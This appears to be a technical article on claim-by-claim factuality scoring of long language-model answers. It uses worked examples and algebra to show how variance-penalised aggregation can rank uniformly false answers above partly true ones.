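# Variance-penalised factuality scores for long answers, and why they can reward consistency over truth

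## How a long answer is checked claim by claim and given one score

A variance-penalised factuality score is a single number for how well the evidence supports a long answer from a language model. An evaluator splits the answer into short claims, scores each one, averages the scores, and subtracts a penalty if they are uneven. The penalty is meant to keep many good claims from hiding a few bad ones. But variance measures how far the claims' scores are from the answer's own average rather than from the truth. An answer that is false from start to finish has a low average and almost no variance, so the penalty barely lowers its score.

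Everything before the subtraction is standard practice, and most evaluators stop there.

### From a biography to a list of verdicts

Suppose someone asks a model about Ada Lindqvist, an invented botanist, and gets this answer:

> Ada Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala in 1871. Her curiosity was a lantern in a dark century. She studied mosses, and in 1902 she became director of the university herbarium.

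The evaluator first extracts the claims. A claim is a short statement that someone can check on its own, so "she" has to become "Ada Lindqvist", and a sentence with three facts in it becomes three claims. The lantern yields nothing that anyone could check. That leaves five:

1. Ada Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist.
2. Ada Lindqvist was born in Uppsala.
3. Ada Lindqvist was born in 1871.
4. Ada Lindqvist studied mosses.
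5. Ada Lindqvist became director of the university herbarium in 1902.

The next step is retrieval, a search of Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim. Suppose the search finds one encyclopedia entry, about a Swedish botanist from Uppsala who wrote on mosses. The entry gives her birth year as 1874 and contains nothing about a herbarium.

A verifier, usually another language model, then compares each claim with the evidence and returns a verdict: 1 if the evidence supports the claim, 0 if it does not. Claims 1, 2 and 4 get a 1. Claim 3 gets a 0 because the entry contradicts it, and claim 5 gets a 0 because the entry is silent. (Some verifiers return a support score instead, a graded value between 0 and 1.)

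The last step turns the five verdicts into one number, and the formula that does this is the aggregation rule. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, define an answer's score as some function of its claims' verdicts and leave open which function. The simplest choice is the plain average, known as factual precision:

$$P = \frac{S}{n}$$

Here $S$ is the number of supported claims and $n$ is the total number of claims. Ada Lindqvist's biography has a precision of 3/5, or 0.6.

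### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The method took its present shape in *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measured how accurately models wrote biographies. It split each text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and reported the percentage that Wikipedia supported. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Stricter schemes, which failed a text over any unsupported piece, would have given zero both to an answer with two thirds of its facts supported and to one with a tenth.

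Human annotators did this for biographies of 183 people, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. An automated version estimated these scores with an error below 2%, and Min and colleagues ran it on 6,500 biographies from 13 further models. Their definition explicitly assumes that nobody disputes whether the source supports a fact, that the source does not conflict with itself, and, most importantly for what follows, that every fact carries equal weight.

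In 2024, Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which was meant for topics beyond biography. It adds one step that rewrites vague claims so they stand alone and another that drops claims irrelevant to the question. It takes its evidence from Google Search.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both earlier methods treat everything in a text as checkable. They found that SAFE extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". VeriScore keeps only claims about an event or a state in the real world, and it uses neighbouring sentences to identify whom a pronoun such as "she" refers to. When three annotators compared the two sets of extracted claims, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. This difference can change the score. One of the earlier methods could have turned the lantern into a sixth claim, which no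 evidence would support, and Lindqvist's precision would have dropped to 0.5 without any change in the facts.

Later tools have mostly reduced the work the procedure requires. *ElementCheck* (2026) lists two of them. VeriFastScore is a small model that extracts and verifies all the claims in roughly one pass, and FaStFact skips some searches when a preliminary check gives a result with high enough confidence.

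### F1@K and the choice of K

Huang and Chen point out that a model can score very high on precision by making only the one claim it is surest of. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained one model with each of five published methods for improving factuality, and one result came close to this. The FAITH method had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers contained 0.6 claims on average, of which 0.4 had support.

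SAFE's remedy, which VeriScore took over, is to combine precision with a rough measure of completeness:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

with a score of 0 when $S = 0$. $K$ is the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete. The combination is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so neither a single safe claim nor a flood of dubious ones does well.

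The score depends heavily on $K$. With $K = 3$, the Lindqvist biography has full recall and an F1@K of 0.75. Its score falls to 0.55 with $K = 6$ and to 0.19 with $K = 26$, the value that Song and colleagues used for biographies. As long as $S$ is no larger than $K$, the formula reduces to $2S/(n+K)$, so a larger $K$ lowers the score by increasing the denominator.

Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared. This gave values from 11 for everyday chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. A model's score therefore depends partly on which other models were in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Papers also use different formulas. Huang and Chen count all claims in recall, supported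 or not, and set $K$ to 100, so F1@K figures from different papers may not be comparable.

Even so, precision and F1@K are still the usual scores. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore's F1 as their main measure on five benchmarks in *Only Say What You Know*, and Amatya and colleagues used precision and F1@K for their comparison in October 2026. Two papers that criticise the approach also start from the observation that most existing work measures precision. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) want something richer than a flat list of independent checks. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) want a better measure of what an answer leaves out.

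Companies use the same procedure. For the tests on public prompts in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model o3 listed the claims in each answer. Other instances of o3 then used a browser to check the claims in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI published the error rate per claim, which is the share of claims that are false, whereas precision is the share that are true.

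### What an average leaves out

Suppose two answers about paracetamol each contain five claims, one of which is false. In the first answer, the error is the year the drug was first sold. In the second, it is the maximum daily dose, which is wrong by a factor of ten and could put a reader in hospital. Both answers have a precision of 0.8, and because $S$ and $n$ are the same, they also have the same F1@K for any $K$.

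Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues measured this effect with 6,733 questions in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025). They had a model write a normal answer to each question, then falsify the most important piece of information and change as little else as possible. On questions with one right answer, the FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. A drop of about this size is expected, because the answers had about 22 claims each, so one flipped verdict lowers the score by about 4.5 points. Precision on just the claims that a model had labelled vital to the question fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. Leaving out the key fact did not lower the FActScore.

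Checklist scoring has a related weakness. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied medical answers that a model grades against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In one example, a hundredfold error in a drug dose left the score practically unchanged. A rubric can miss such an error because none of its criteria mention the dose. With claim-by-claim scoring, the dose may well be marked wrong, but averaging it with the other claims dilutes its effect on the score.

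The ranking of real models can also depend on the measure used. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanies the system card, o3 had a slightly smaller share of incorrect claims than the older GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a larger share of answers with at least one major error (22.0% against 20.6%). This may be partly because o3 made more claims per answer (it averaged 7.7 correct ones against 6.8), which gave it more chances to make a major error. The share of incorrect claims also includes minor errors, which the other measure leaves out. The chart therefore shows that the share of incorrect claims was a poor guide to the share of answers with a major error, but it does not prove that o3's errors clustered differently.

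### Variance and standard deviation

Variance is the usual measure of how uneven a set of numbers is. To compute it, take each number's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. The verdicts on Ada Lindqvist were 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.6:

| Claim | Verdict | Distance from 0.6 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish botanist | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Born in Uppsala | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
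| Born in 1871 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.36 |
| Studied mosses | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Director in 1902 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.36 |

The squares add up to 1.20, and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.24. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.49, and it has the advantage of being on the same scale as the verdicts. (Statisticians who treat the five claims as a sample from something larger divide by four instead, which gives 0.30 and 0.55.)

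Suppose the verifier had instead returned graded support scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 for the same claims. The average is still 0.6, but the variance falls to 0.108 and the standard deviation to about 0.33. A penalty based on spread would shrink by a third or more, even though the biography is the same and only the verifier's scores are less extreme.

The two paracetamol answers both have a variance of 0.16, so variance, like the average, does not distinguish the wrong year from the wrong dose. Variance is also zero whether all five claims score 0 or all five score 1.

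### Spread over what?

"Variance" on its own is ambiguous here because several things can vary when people score answers, and a paper about penalising one of them may be unrelated to the others.

- Claims within one answer. This is the spread in the table above, and the only kind that bears directly on a few bad claims among many good ones.
- Repeated samples. Ask a model the same question ten times and it may give ten different answers. FAITH uses this kind of spread to estimate whether the model knows something: as Amatya and colleagues describe it, the method samples several answers to each training question and computes how consistent they are.
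- Verifiers. Two verifiers can disagree about the same claim. When Amatya and colleagues regraded answers to TruthfulQA, a set of short questions, with a second judge model, up to a third of the labels changed.
- Readings of the question. "Who won the Open in 2019?" has one answer for golf and another for tennis, and a model might do well on one reading and badly on the other.
- Answers in a benchmark. A model can be good on some prompts and hopeless on others. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% to 16% as Min and colleagues moved from well-known people to obscure ones.

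The spread across samples can be zero while the spread across claims is near its maximum. This happens when a model gives the same answer every time and about half of the claims in it are true.

### Support, truth and agreement

A verdict of 1 means that a particular source supports the claim. Min and colleagues chose this definition on the grounds that sources conflict and users should pick one they trust. A verdict of 0 therefore does not mean the claim is false, and Lindqvist may well have run the herbarium even though that claim scored 0.

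Search results often neither support nor contradict a claim. When annotators working for Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with search results, they marked 176 as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive. VeriScore counts the inconclusive claims as unsupported. Jafari and colleagues label contradicted and unsupported claims separately, and they also find that contradicted claims are a small minority. "Not supported" was the largest group for every model and dataset they tried. The verdicts also depend on the source. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that wrote long answers. An answer whose verdicts are all 0 could be entirely false, or it could be about someone the source hardly covers.

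Claims can agree with each other and still be false. If Lindqvist was born in 1874, then "born in 1871" and "turned thirty in 1901" are consistent but both wrong. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore would not detect this agreement because, as *EAVer* (2026) points out, they verify each claim independently. Low variance in the scores doesn't show that the claims agree either. An answer that gives her birth year as 1871 in one paragraph and 1880 in another contradicts itself, but both claims score 0, so the variance of their scores is zero.

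## Design choices in a spread penalty, and other ways to make serious errors count

In its simplest form, a variance-penalised score is

$$\text{score} = m - \lambda s$$

Here $m$ is the average of the results for an answer's claims, $s$ is their spread, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much a given spread lowers the score. The Lindqvist biography has an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.24, so with $\lambda = 1$ its score drops from 0.6 to 0.36.

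### Why an evaluator might want a penalty

Readers can't see which of an answer's claims have support, so if 20% lack it, a reader who cannot check everything has to be suspicious of the whole answer. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) take this idea furthest in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, arguing that in an audit a single false statement may invalidate the whole text. Their tool, HallDetect, checks a text such as a summary against its source document.

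Harm may also grow faster than the number of errors. A reader may notice one wrong figure in a medical answer because it looks odd next to the right ones, but miss two wrong figures that agree with each other. This is a reason for some extra penalty, but variance is a poor fit because each further false claim adds less to it. In a five-claim answer, the first false claim adds 0.16 to the variance, the second adds 0.08, and the third adds nothing.

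Another argument for penalising spread concerns trust. Readers can learn to discount a source that is always mediocre, but an erratic one is hard to correct for. Ding (2025), in *Variance-Bounded Evaluation of Entity-Centric AI Systems Without Ground Truth*, makes this argument about systems that answer ambiguous questions, treating a system as reliable if it does well on every plausible reading and brittle if its success varies between readings. The argument is convincing for a system that people use many times, but its implications are less clear for the claims inside one answer, which all reach the reader together.

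### From share portfolios to claims

The best-known formula of this kind comes from finance. In *Portfolio Selection* (1952), Markowitz rejected the rule that investors should maximise expected return, and considered instead a rule that treats expected return as desirable and variance of return as undesirable. Finance textbooks often write this trade-off as the mean return minus a constant times the variance, where the constant expresses how much an investor dislikes risk.

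The reasoning depends on uncertainty. An investor buys shares before knowing the return and gets only one outcome, so it makes sense to give up some expected return for a narrower range of outcomes. A finished answer has a fixed total. Three of Lindqvist's five claims have support, and that will not change after someone reads the answer.

Imagining a reader who remembers one claim at random and acts on it brings the uncertainty back, but this reader has no use for the variance. The outcome is 1 with probability $P$, the answer's precision, and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $P(1-P)$. Ding uses the same device for interpretations of a question, drawing an interpretation at random instead of a claim. When the only possible outcomes are 1 and 0, both cautious and reckless people should prefer a higher chance of 1, and precision already gives that chance.

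A penalty on claims also measures a different kind of variation from the one that concerned Markowitz. It measures how much the claims differ from each other once they have been scored, whereas he was concerned with the variance of the whole portfolio's return, which depends on whether its shares fail together. In a passage that McGraw Hill's *Economics (McConnell) AP Edition, 19th Edition* quotes, he points out that sixty railway securities are less well diversified than a mix of railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do poorly at the same time.

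The average and the penalised score can rank portfolios differently. Suppose sixty railway shares all return exactly 0% in some year, while in a mixed portfolio half the shares gain 20% and half lose 10%. The mixed portfolio has an average return of 5%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points among its shares. With $\lambda = 1$, it scores 5 − 15 = −10, while the railway shares score 0.

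The financial argument applies better to a system's results across many answers. A hospital choosing a model does not know which answers its doctors will get, so it could reasonably accept slightly lower average precision in return for fewer terrible answers. That would be a penalty on spread across answers, though, rather than across claims. Palomar (2024) writes in *Portfolio Optimization* that even in finance, most practitioners combine the plain formula with several heuristics or avoid it altogether.

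### What published scores subtract

No widely used factuality benchmark appears to subtract the spread over an answer's claims. Published scores that penalise spread measure it over something else:

- Ding's VB-Score subtracts the standard deviation over readings of a question.
- *LegalEval-Q* (2025), a benchmark for legal writing, marks a model down when its scores differ between test samples.
- *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) has an agent score the same text five times and takes points off the agent if the scores disagree.

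The closest method to a variance-penalised factuality score is one for training models in mathematical reasoning. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) penalises spread across the steps of a single solution. A model scores each step by estimating the chance of success at that step, without comparing anything with evidence.

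| Source | What varies | Form, with $s$ as the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ding | Readings of a question | $m - \alpha s$ |
| *LegalEval-Q* | Test samples | $m^2/(m+s)$ |
| *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* | Repeated scorings of one text | $0.25\,(1-5s)$, as one of four terms |
| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | Neighbouring reasoning steps | $m\,e^{-2s/m}$ |

Variance can also serve as a warning without being part of a score. *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (2025) flags a word or part of a word when its variance across repeated generations exceeds a threshold.

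### Building a penalty for claims

Someone who wants to penalise spread over claims therefore has to build the score from parts. This is easy because aggregation is a separate step. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) treats aggregation as its own stage, after splitting the answer and scoring the pieces, so the same claim scores can go into any formula.

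The evaluator first has to decide which pieces to compare. If the unit is the sentence, a sentence with one true and one false claim averages 0.5, and an answer made up entirely of such sentences shows no spread. Comparing only neighbouring pieces can also miss errors. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues compute spread within windows of three steps, since their solutions usually have only 12 to 18 steps and larger windows would leave few segments to compare. If the verdicts on six claims were 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the variance over the whole answer would be 0.25, the highest possible. Neither window of three would show any spread, so a wholly false paragraph could go unnoticed.

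The choice between variance and standard deviation can greatly change the size of the penalty. For results between 0 and 1, the variance never exceeds 0.25, while the standard deviation can reach 0.5. The gap is proportionally widest for nearly perfect answers. If one claim in twenty is false, precision is 0.95, the variance is just under 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.22. With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting the variance gives a score of 0.90, but subtracting the standard deviation gives 0.73, a harsh penalty for one error.

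A third measure, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the average, so the same spread counts as worse when the average is low. An answer with four of five claims supported and another with one of five have the same variance and standard deviation, but their coefficients of variation are 0.5 and 2. The measure is undefined when the average is zero, so Rezaei Ravari and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator.

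Next comes the choice between subtracting the penalty and multiplying by it. Multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 removes a share of the average, so the score cannot go below zero. Subtraction can push it there. Here is what four formulas would give for five-claim answers with yes-or-no verdicts, taking $\lambda = 1$ for the two subtractions and leaving out the small constant:

| Supported claims | $m$ − variance | $m - s$ | $m^2/(m+s)$ | $m\,e^{-2s/m}$ |
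|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.07 | below 0.01 |

An answer with one error can thus score anywhere from 0.29 to 0.64. The exponential form is the most severe. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues soften it by weighting the penalised score at 60% and the plain average at 40%, so the penalty can never remove more than 60% of a window's average.

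None of these formulas has a natural value for $\lambda$. In finance, the constant describes how much return an investor would give up for less risk, but claims have no obvious equivalent, and published values are conventions. Ding keeps the weight between 0 and 1, while Rezaei Ravari and colleagues use 2. The factor of 5 in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* was chosen so that an agent at the paper's stability limit, a standard deviation of 0.10, loses half of its stability points. The paper still describes its combined score as a convenience, not a validated measure.

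Compare this with a penalty whose size has a clear meaning. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points, and declining to answer scores 0. A system that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - k(1-p)$ points from answering, which is more than zero only if

$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

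With $k = 4$, the threshold is 80%, so choosing $k$ sets how sure a system should be before it answers. There is no similar way to interpret $\lambda$, so a reasonable precaution is to report results for several values of it, as Ding recommends for some other settings of VB-Score.

Designers also have to decide how to handle negative scores. VB-Score can fall below zero even when the weight is between 0 and 1, contrary to Ding's statement that it then always lies between 0 and 1: a success rate of 0.2 with a weight of 1 gives −0.2, as in the table. Designers commonly replace negative scores with zero. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, does this when it reports scores that several penalties have pushed below zero. With the standard deviation and $\lambda = 1$, every answer that has some supported claims, but fewer than half, scores below zero. If these scores were replaced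 with zero, an answer with 40% of its claims supported would tie with one that has none.

The formula can fail on very short answers. A single claim has no spread, so it gets no penalty whether it is true or false. The version of the standard deviation that divides by $n-1$ is undefined for one claim, because $n-1$ is zero. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues set the spread of a one-step window to zero. An answer with no claims has no average either, and the convention for scoring such answers can matter more than the penalty. Amatya and colleagues gave them a precision of zero. Leaving them out would have raised FAITH's precision on one set of prompts from 0.101 to 0.781.

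Another option is to report the mean and the spread separately instead of combining them. *CreditAudit* (2026) does this for benchmark scores, reporting each model's average over several system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) alongside its standard deviation. This removes the need to agree on $\lambda$, but it no longer gives a single ranking.

### The minimum and the geometric mean

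Some rules keep good parts from hiding bad ones without measuring spread. The bluntest is to take the lowest score. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make long videos, does this for honesty, so episodes with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 together get 0.6 rather than their average of 0.75. It uses ordinary averages and geometric means for other qualities, on the grounds that different requirements call for different operations.

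With yes-or-no verdicts, the minimum is 0 if any claim fails. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. An answer with 22 claims then has only a 32% chance of a perfect score, so the result depends on length as much as accuracy. Graded support scores make the minimum less harsh, but the result then depends entirely on the verifier's lowest score, which may be a mistake.

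The minimum has an advantage over multiplying the scores. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks a model to state its confidence in each claim, then combines these into a confidence for the whole response. If the model gives 80% to every step of an incorrect ten-step solution, the product is 11%, which is sensible for the whole solution even though the model was overconfident at every step. Under the minimum, the response's confidence falls to 11% only if the model gives 11% to at least one step. This pushes the model to identify the step most likely to be wrong.

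The geometric mean is a compromise. For $n$ support scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$G = \left(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n\right)^{1/n}$$

The graded scores for Lindqvist's biography (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2) have an average of 0.6 and a geometric mean, $G$, of 0.48. When the scores are close together, $G$ is approximately the average minus a mild spread penalty, which equals the variance divided by twice the average, so nobody has to choose a weight for the penalty. $G$ is also monotonic, meaning that better support for one claim never lowers the answer's score.

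HallDetect uses a harsher version. For each claim, it finds the source passages that most support and most contradict it, then subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of support. It takes the geometric mean over all claims, but if any claim scores zero or less, it sets the mean to zero and flags the text. Oukelmoun and colleagues chose this rule because they care more about catching every bad text than about avoiding false alarms.

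With the cut-off, a small change in one claim's score can sharply lower the overall score. If nine claims score 0.95 and a tenth scores 0.01, their geometric mean is 0.60 and the text passes. If the tenth claim's score falls to −0.01, the mean becomes 0 and the text fails. Claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts score near zero, so small errors by the verifier could decide the outcome.

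### Weighting claims by importance

Neither the minimum nor the geometric mean can distinguish a wrong paracetamol dose from a wrong year of first sale if the verifier gives both claims the same score. For that, the evaluator has to say which claims matter. The simplest way is a weighted average:

$$P_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the verdict on claim $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. If the dose has a weight of 5 and the other four claims have a weight of 1, the answer with the wrong year scores 8/9, or 0.89, and the answer with the wrong dose scores 4/9, or 0.44. Both had a plain precision of 0.8.

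The difficulty is obtaining the weights. Jafari and colleagues ask a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 on how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them in chosen proportions, so a fact rated 1 on both scales gets a weight of zero. They apply these weights only to the facts an answer should have included, but the claims it made could be rated the same way.

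Wanner and colleagues have a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, rather than giving it an exact weight. One of their measures flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support. On questions with one right answer, it flagged 90% of the answers they had falsified, but also 45% of the normal ones. The gap was much smaller on open-ended questions, at 74% and 53%. Open-ended answers contained about 11 vital claims each, compared with about 4 for the others, and in a biography it is unclear whether someone's birthplace matters more than their job. Wanner and colleagues also tried weights that fall steadily with a claim's rank, but they consider the underlying assumption too strong for most cases and leave open where the weights should come from.

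Weighting statements by importance also does not replace checking whether they are correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scores medical answers by how much risky language they contain, and gives explicit dose changes more weight than general mentions of medication. It does not assess whether the advice is correct, so even a correct dose instruction raises the risk score.

### Charging more for serious errors

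Two benchmarks from 2026 give false statements an explicit price. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues, GAMUT, grades an answer against a list of facts that a complete answer should contain. For each fact, the answer can meet the check, partly meet it, omit the fact or contradict it. With $M$, $H$, $O$ and $C$ as the numbers of checks in these four groups, the score is

$$\frac{M + 0.5H - 2C}{M + H + O + 2C}$$

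Chen and colleagues' score runs from −1 to 1. An answer that meets nine checks and omits the tenth fact scores 0.9. If it contradicts the tenth fact instead, it scores 7/11, or 0.64, because the contradiction both takes away credit and counts double in the denominator. Chen and colleagues want a cautious answer to rank above one that is confidently wrong. Adding a contradiction never raises an answer's score under their formula, though it can under a spread penalty.

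GAMUT computes this score separately for three tiers of importance and combines them with weights of 0.6 for critical facts, 0.3 for valuable ones and 0.1 for background. If a question has no checks in one tier, that tier's weight goes to the others. The fixed weights keep a long list of background checks from outweighing a few critical ones.

Suppose a question about paracetamol had two checks in each tier, with the dose among the critical facts and the year of first sale among the background facts. An answer that contradicts only the year would score 0.87, while one that contradicts only the dose would score 0.20. GAMUT's main gap is that it checks only the facts on its list. If the list names seven dishes, mentioning an eighth doesn't change the score, so a false claim about something not on the list may go unpenalised.

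*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of 230 financial tasks from NashNova Research, also audits the claims that an answer actually makes. An answer earns up to 100 points on a rubric for its question, and errors then cost points according to their severity:

| Severity | Points lost | Highest possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: does not weaken what the question asks for | 3 | No cap |
| Major: weakens a substantive fact, explanation or comparison | 12 | No cap |
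| Critical: for example, reverses the core conclusion | 25 | 60 |
| Fundamental: inverts the question's core concept or task | 80 | 20 |

The fundamental level exists only for errors that the rubric anticipates, and the minor level only for errors that the claim audit finds. The final score is

$$Q = \min\left\{\text{cap},\ \max\left[0,\ W - D_{\text{rubric}} - D_{\text{audit}}\right]\right\}$$

where $W$ is the number of points earned and the two $D$ terms are the deductions from the rubric and from the claim audit.

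Errors with the same root cause count only once. Suppose a report on a company would have earned 95 points, but it uses a share count that is ten times too high. That error also makes the market value, the price-to-earnings ratio and the final recommendation wrong, so four claims are false. The evaluator makes one critical deduction of 25 points rather than four separate ones. If the report has already lost 10 points on a rubric item because of the error, the evaluator deducts only the remaining 15. That leaves 70 points, and the cap then lowers the score to 60. A plain average would have counted all four false claims, and a variance penalty would have depended on how many true claims the report also contained.

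The audit deducts points only for claims that outside evidence refutes. This restraint seems justified; if a claim counted as a hallucination merely because the agent's own record of its work did not support it, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would have been false alarms. Adding the audit to the rubric lowered the leading system's score by 7.58 points and moved it to fourth place out of 18. The point values are as much a matter of convention as $\lambda$ is, but they have the advantage that a financial analyst can read "25 points for reversing the conclusion" and disagree with it.

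### Choosing a rule by its properties

Instead of trying out formulas, an evaluator can write down what a rule must do and see which formulas remain. Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, did this for explanations of scientific and medical predictions. They wanted to know how well each claim in an explanation matched the criteria that experts use. A claim could match several criteria to different degrees, and they needed one score for it. They set four requirements:

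1. Matching one criterion is enough for credit.
2. Weaker matches with other criteria do not reduce that credit.
3. A claim that matches only one criterion keeps the score for that criterion.
4. No combination of partial matches scores higher than the best single match.

They proved that only the maximum satisfies all four requirements. The core of the argument is that a claim with only its best match has that match's score (requirement 3). Adding the weaker matches cannot lower the score (requirement 2) or raise it above the best match's score (requirement 4), so the score does not change.

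Taking the maximum makes sense here because Havaldar and colleagues apply it to the criteria for one claim, then average over claims as usual. Taking the maximum across all the claims in an answer would be absurd, since one true claim would give the whole answer full marks.

The same argument works in reverse for claims, however. Suppose a one-claim answer must keep its claim's score, adding better-supported claims must never raise an answer's score, and no answer may score lower than its worst claim. Taking the lowest claim score is the only rule that meets all three requirements. Few evaluators would accept the second, because it means a hundred true claims and one false one score no higher than the false one alone. A spread penalty doesn't meet the second requirement either, and it can break the third by scoring an answer below its worst claim. Subtracting the standard deviation from the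 average gave the answer with one supported claim in five a score of −0.20, although none of its claims scored less than 0.

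## What the algebra shows for a single answer

The answer that scored −0.20 had one supported claim out of five. If that claim had also been unsupported, all five verdicts would have been 0, with no spread, and the answer would have scored 0, which is 0.20 higher.

How often a variance-penalised score can reward consistency over truth depends on the formula, the penalty weight and the number of claims, and algebra gives exact limits. The results about claims follow from the definitions of the average and the standard deviation, not from published work on factuality scores, although economists and engineers reached several of them long ago for other purposes. To keep the language simple, we assume for now that the verdicts are correct, so supported claims are true and unsupported ones are false.

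### Spread and level

A perfect answer has a result of 1 for every claim, so one way to measure an answer's total error is the average squared distance of its results from 1. Each distance splits into two steps, one from 1 to the answer's average $m$ and one from the average to the claim's own result $x_i$:

$$1 - x_i = (1 - m) + (m - x_i)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and the cross term $2(1-m)(m-x_i)$. The differences $m - x_i$ add up to zero over the whole answer, so the cross terms cancel, which leaves

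$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1-x_i)^2 = s^2 + (1-m)^2$$

The term $s^2$ is the variance, and $(1-m)^2$ is the level error, which measures how far the answer as a whole falls short of the truth. A spread penalty penalises the variance but not the level error. The score still includes the average, so a uniformly false answer scores low, but the extra penalty meant to make errors count for more does not apply to it.

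For the Lindqvist biography, the variance is 0.24 and the level error is 0.4² = 0.16. They add up to 0.40, which is also the share of its claims that lack support. With yes-or-no verdicts, the total error always equals this share, $1-P$, because squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it. The variance is $P(1-P)$, a fraction $P$ of the total, so the penalty captures a smaller share of the error when fewer claims are true. It captures 95% of the error when 95% of the claims are true, 10% when 10% are true, and nothing when none are true.

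Quality control has a close parallel. NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, defines the index $C_p$ as the width of a product's permitted range divided by six standard deviations. If parts may measure from 8 to 20 and their standard deviation is 2, $C_p$ is 12/12 = 1. The formula does not include the average size, so parts with the same standard deviation but an average size of 26 would also have a $C_p$ of 1, although nearly all of them would be too big.

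Another index on the page, $C_{pm}$, replaces the standard deviation with $\sqrt{s^2 + (m-T)^2}$, where $T$ is the target size. The two terms under the square root are the same as in the formula for claims, with $T$ in place of 1. For a target of 14, the index is 1 when the machine's average is 14, 0.71 when the average is 16 and 0.16 when it is 26.

### Ten claims

With yes-or-no verdicts, subtracting the standard deviation gives a score of

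$$P - \lambda\sqrt{P(1-P)}$$

Here is what this formula gives for an answer with ten claims, next to the version that subtracts the variance:

| True claims | Standard deviation, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Standard deviation, $\lambda = 1$ | Variance, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.07 | −0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
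| 5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the penalty uses the standard deviation and $\lambda = 0.5$, a wholly false answer scores higher than one with a single true claim and ties with one that has two. When $\lambda = 1$, it scores higher than an answer with four true claims and ties with one that has five.

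The general rule takes two lines. The score is negative when $P < \lambda\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. Squaring both sides and dividing by $P$ gives $P < \lambda^2(1-P)$, so the score is below zero whenever

$$0 < P < \frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2}$$

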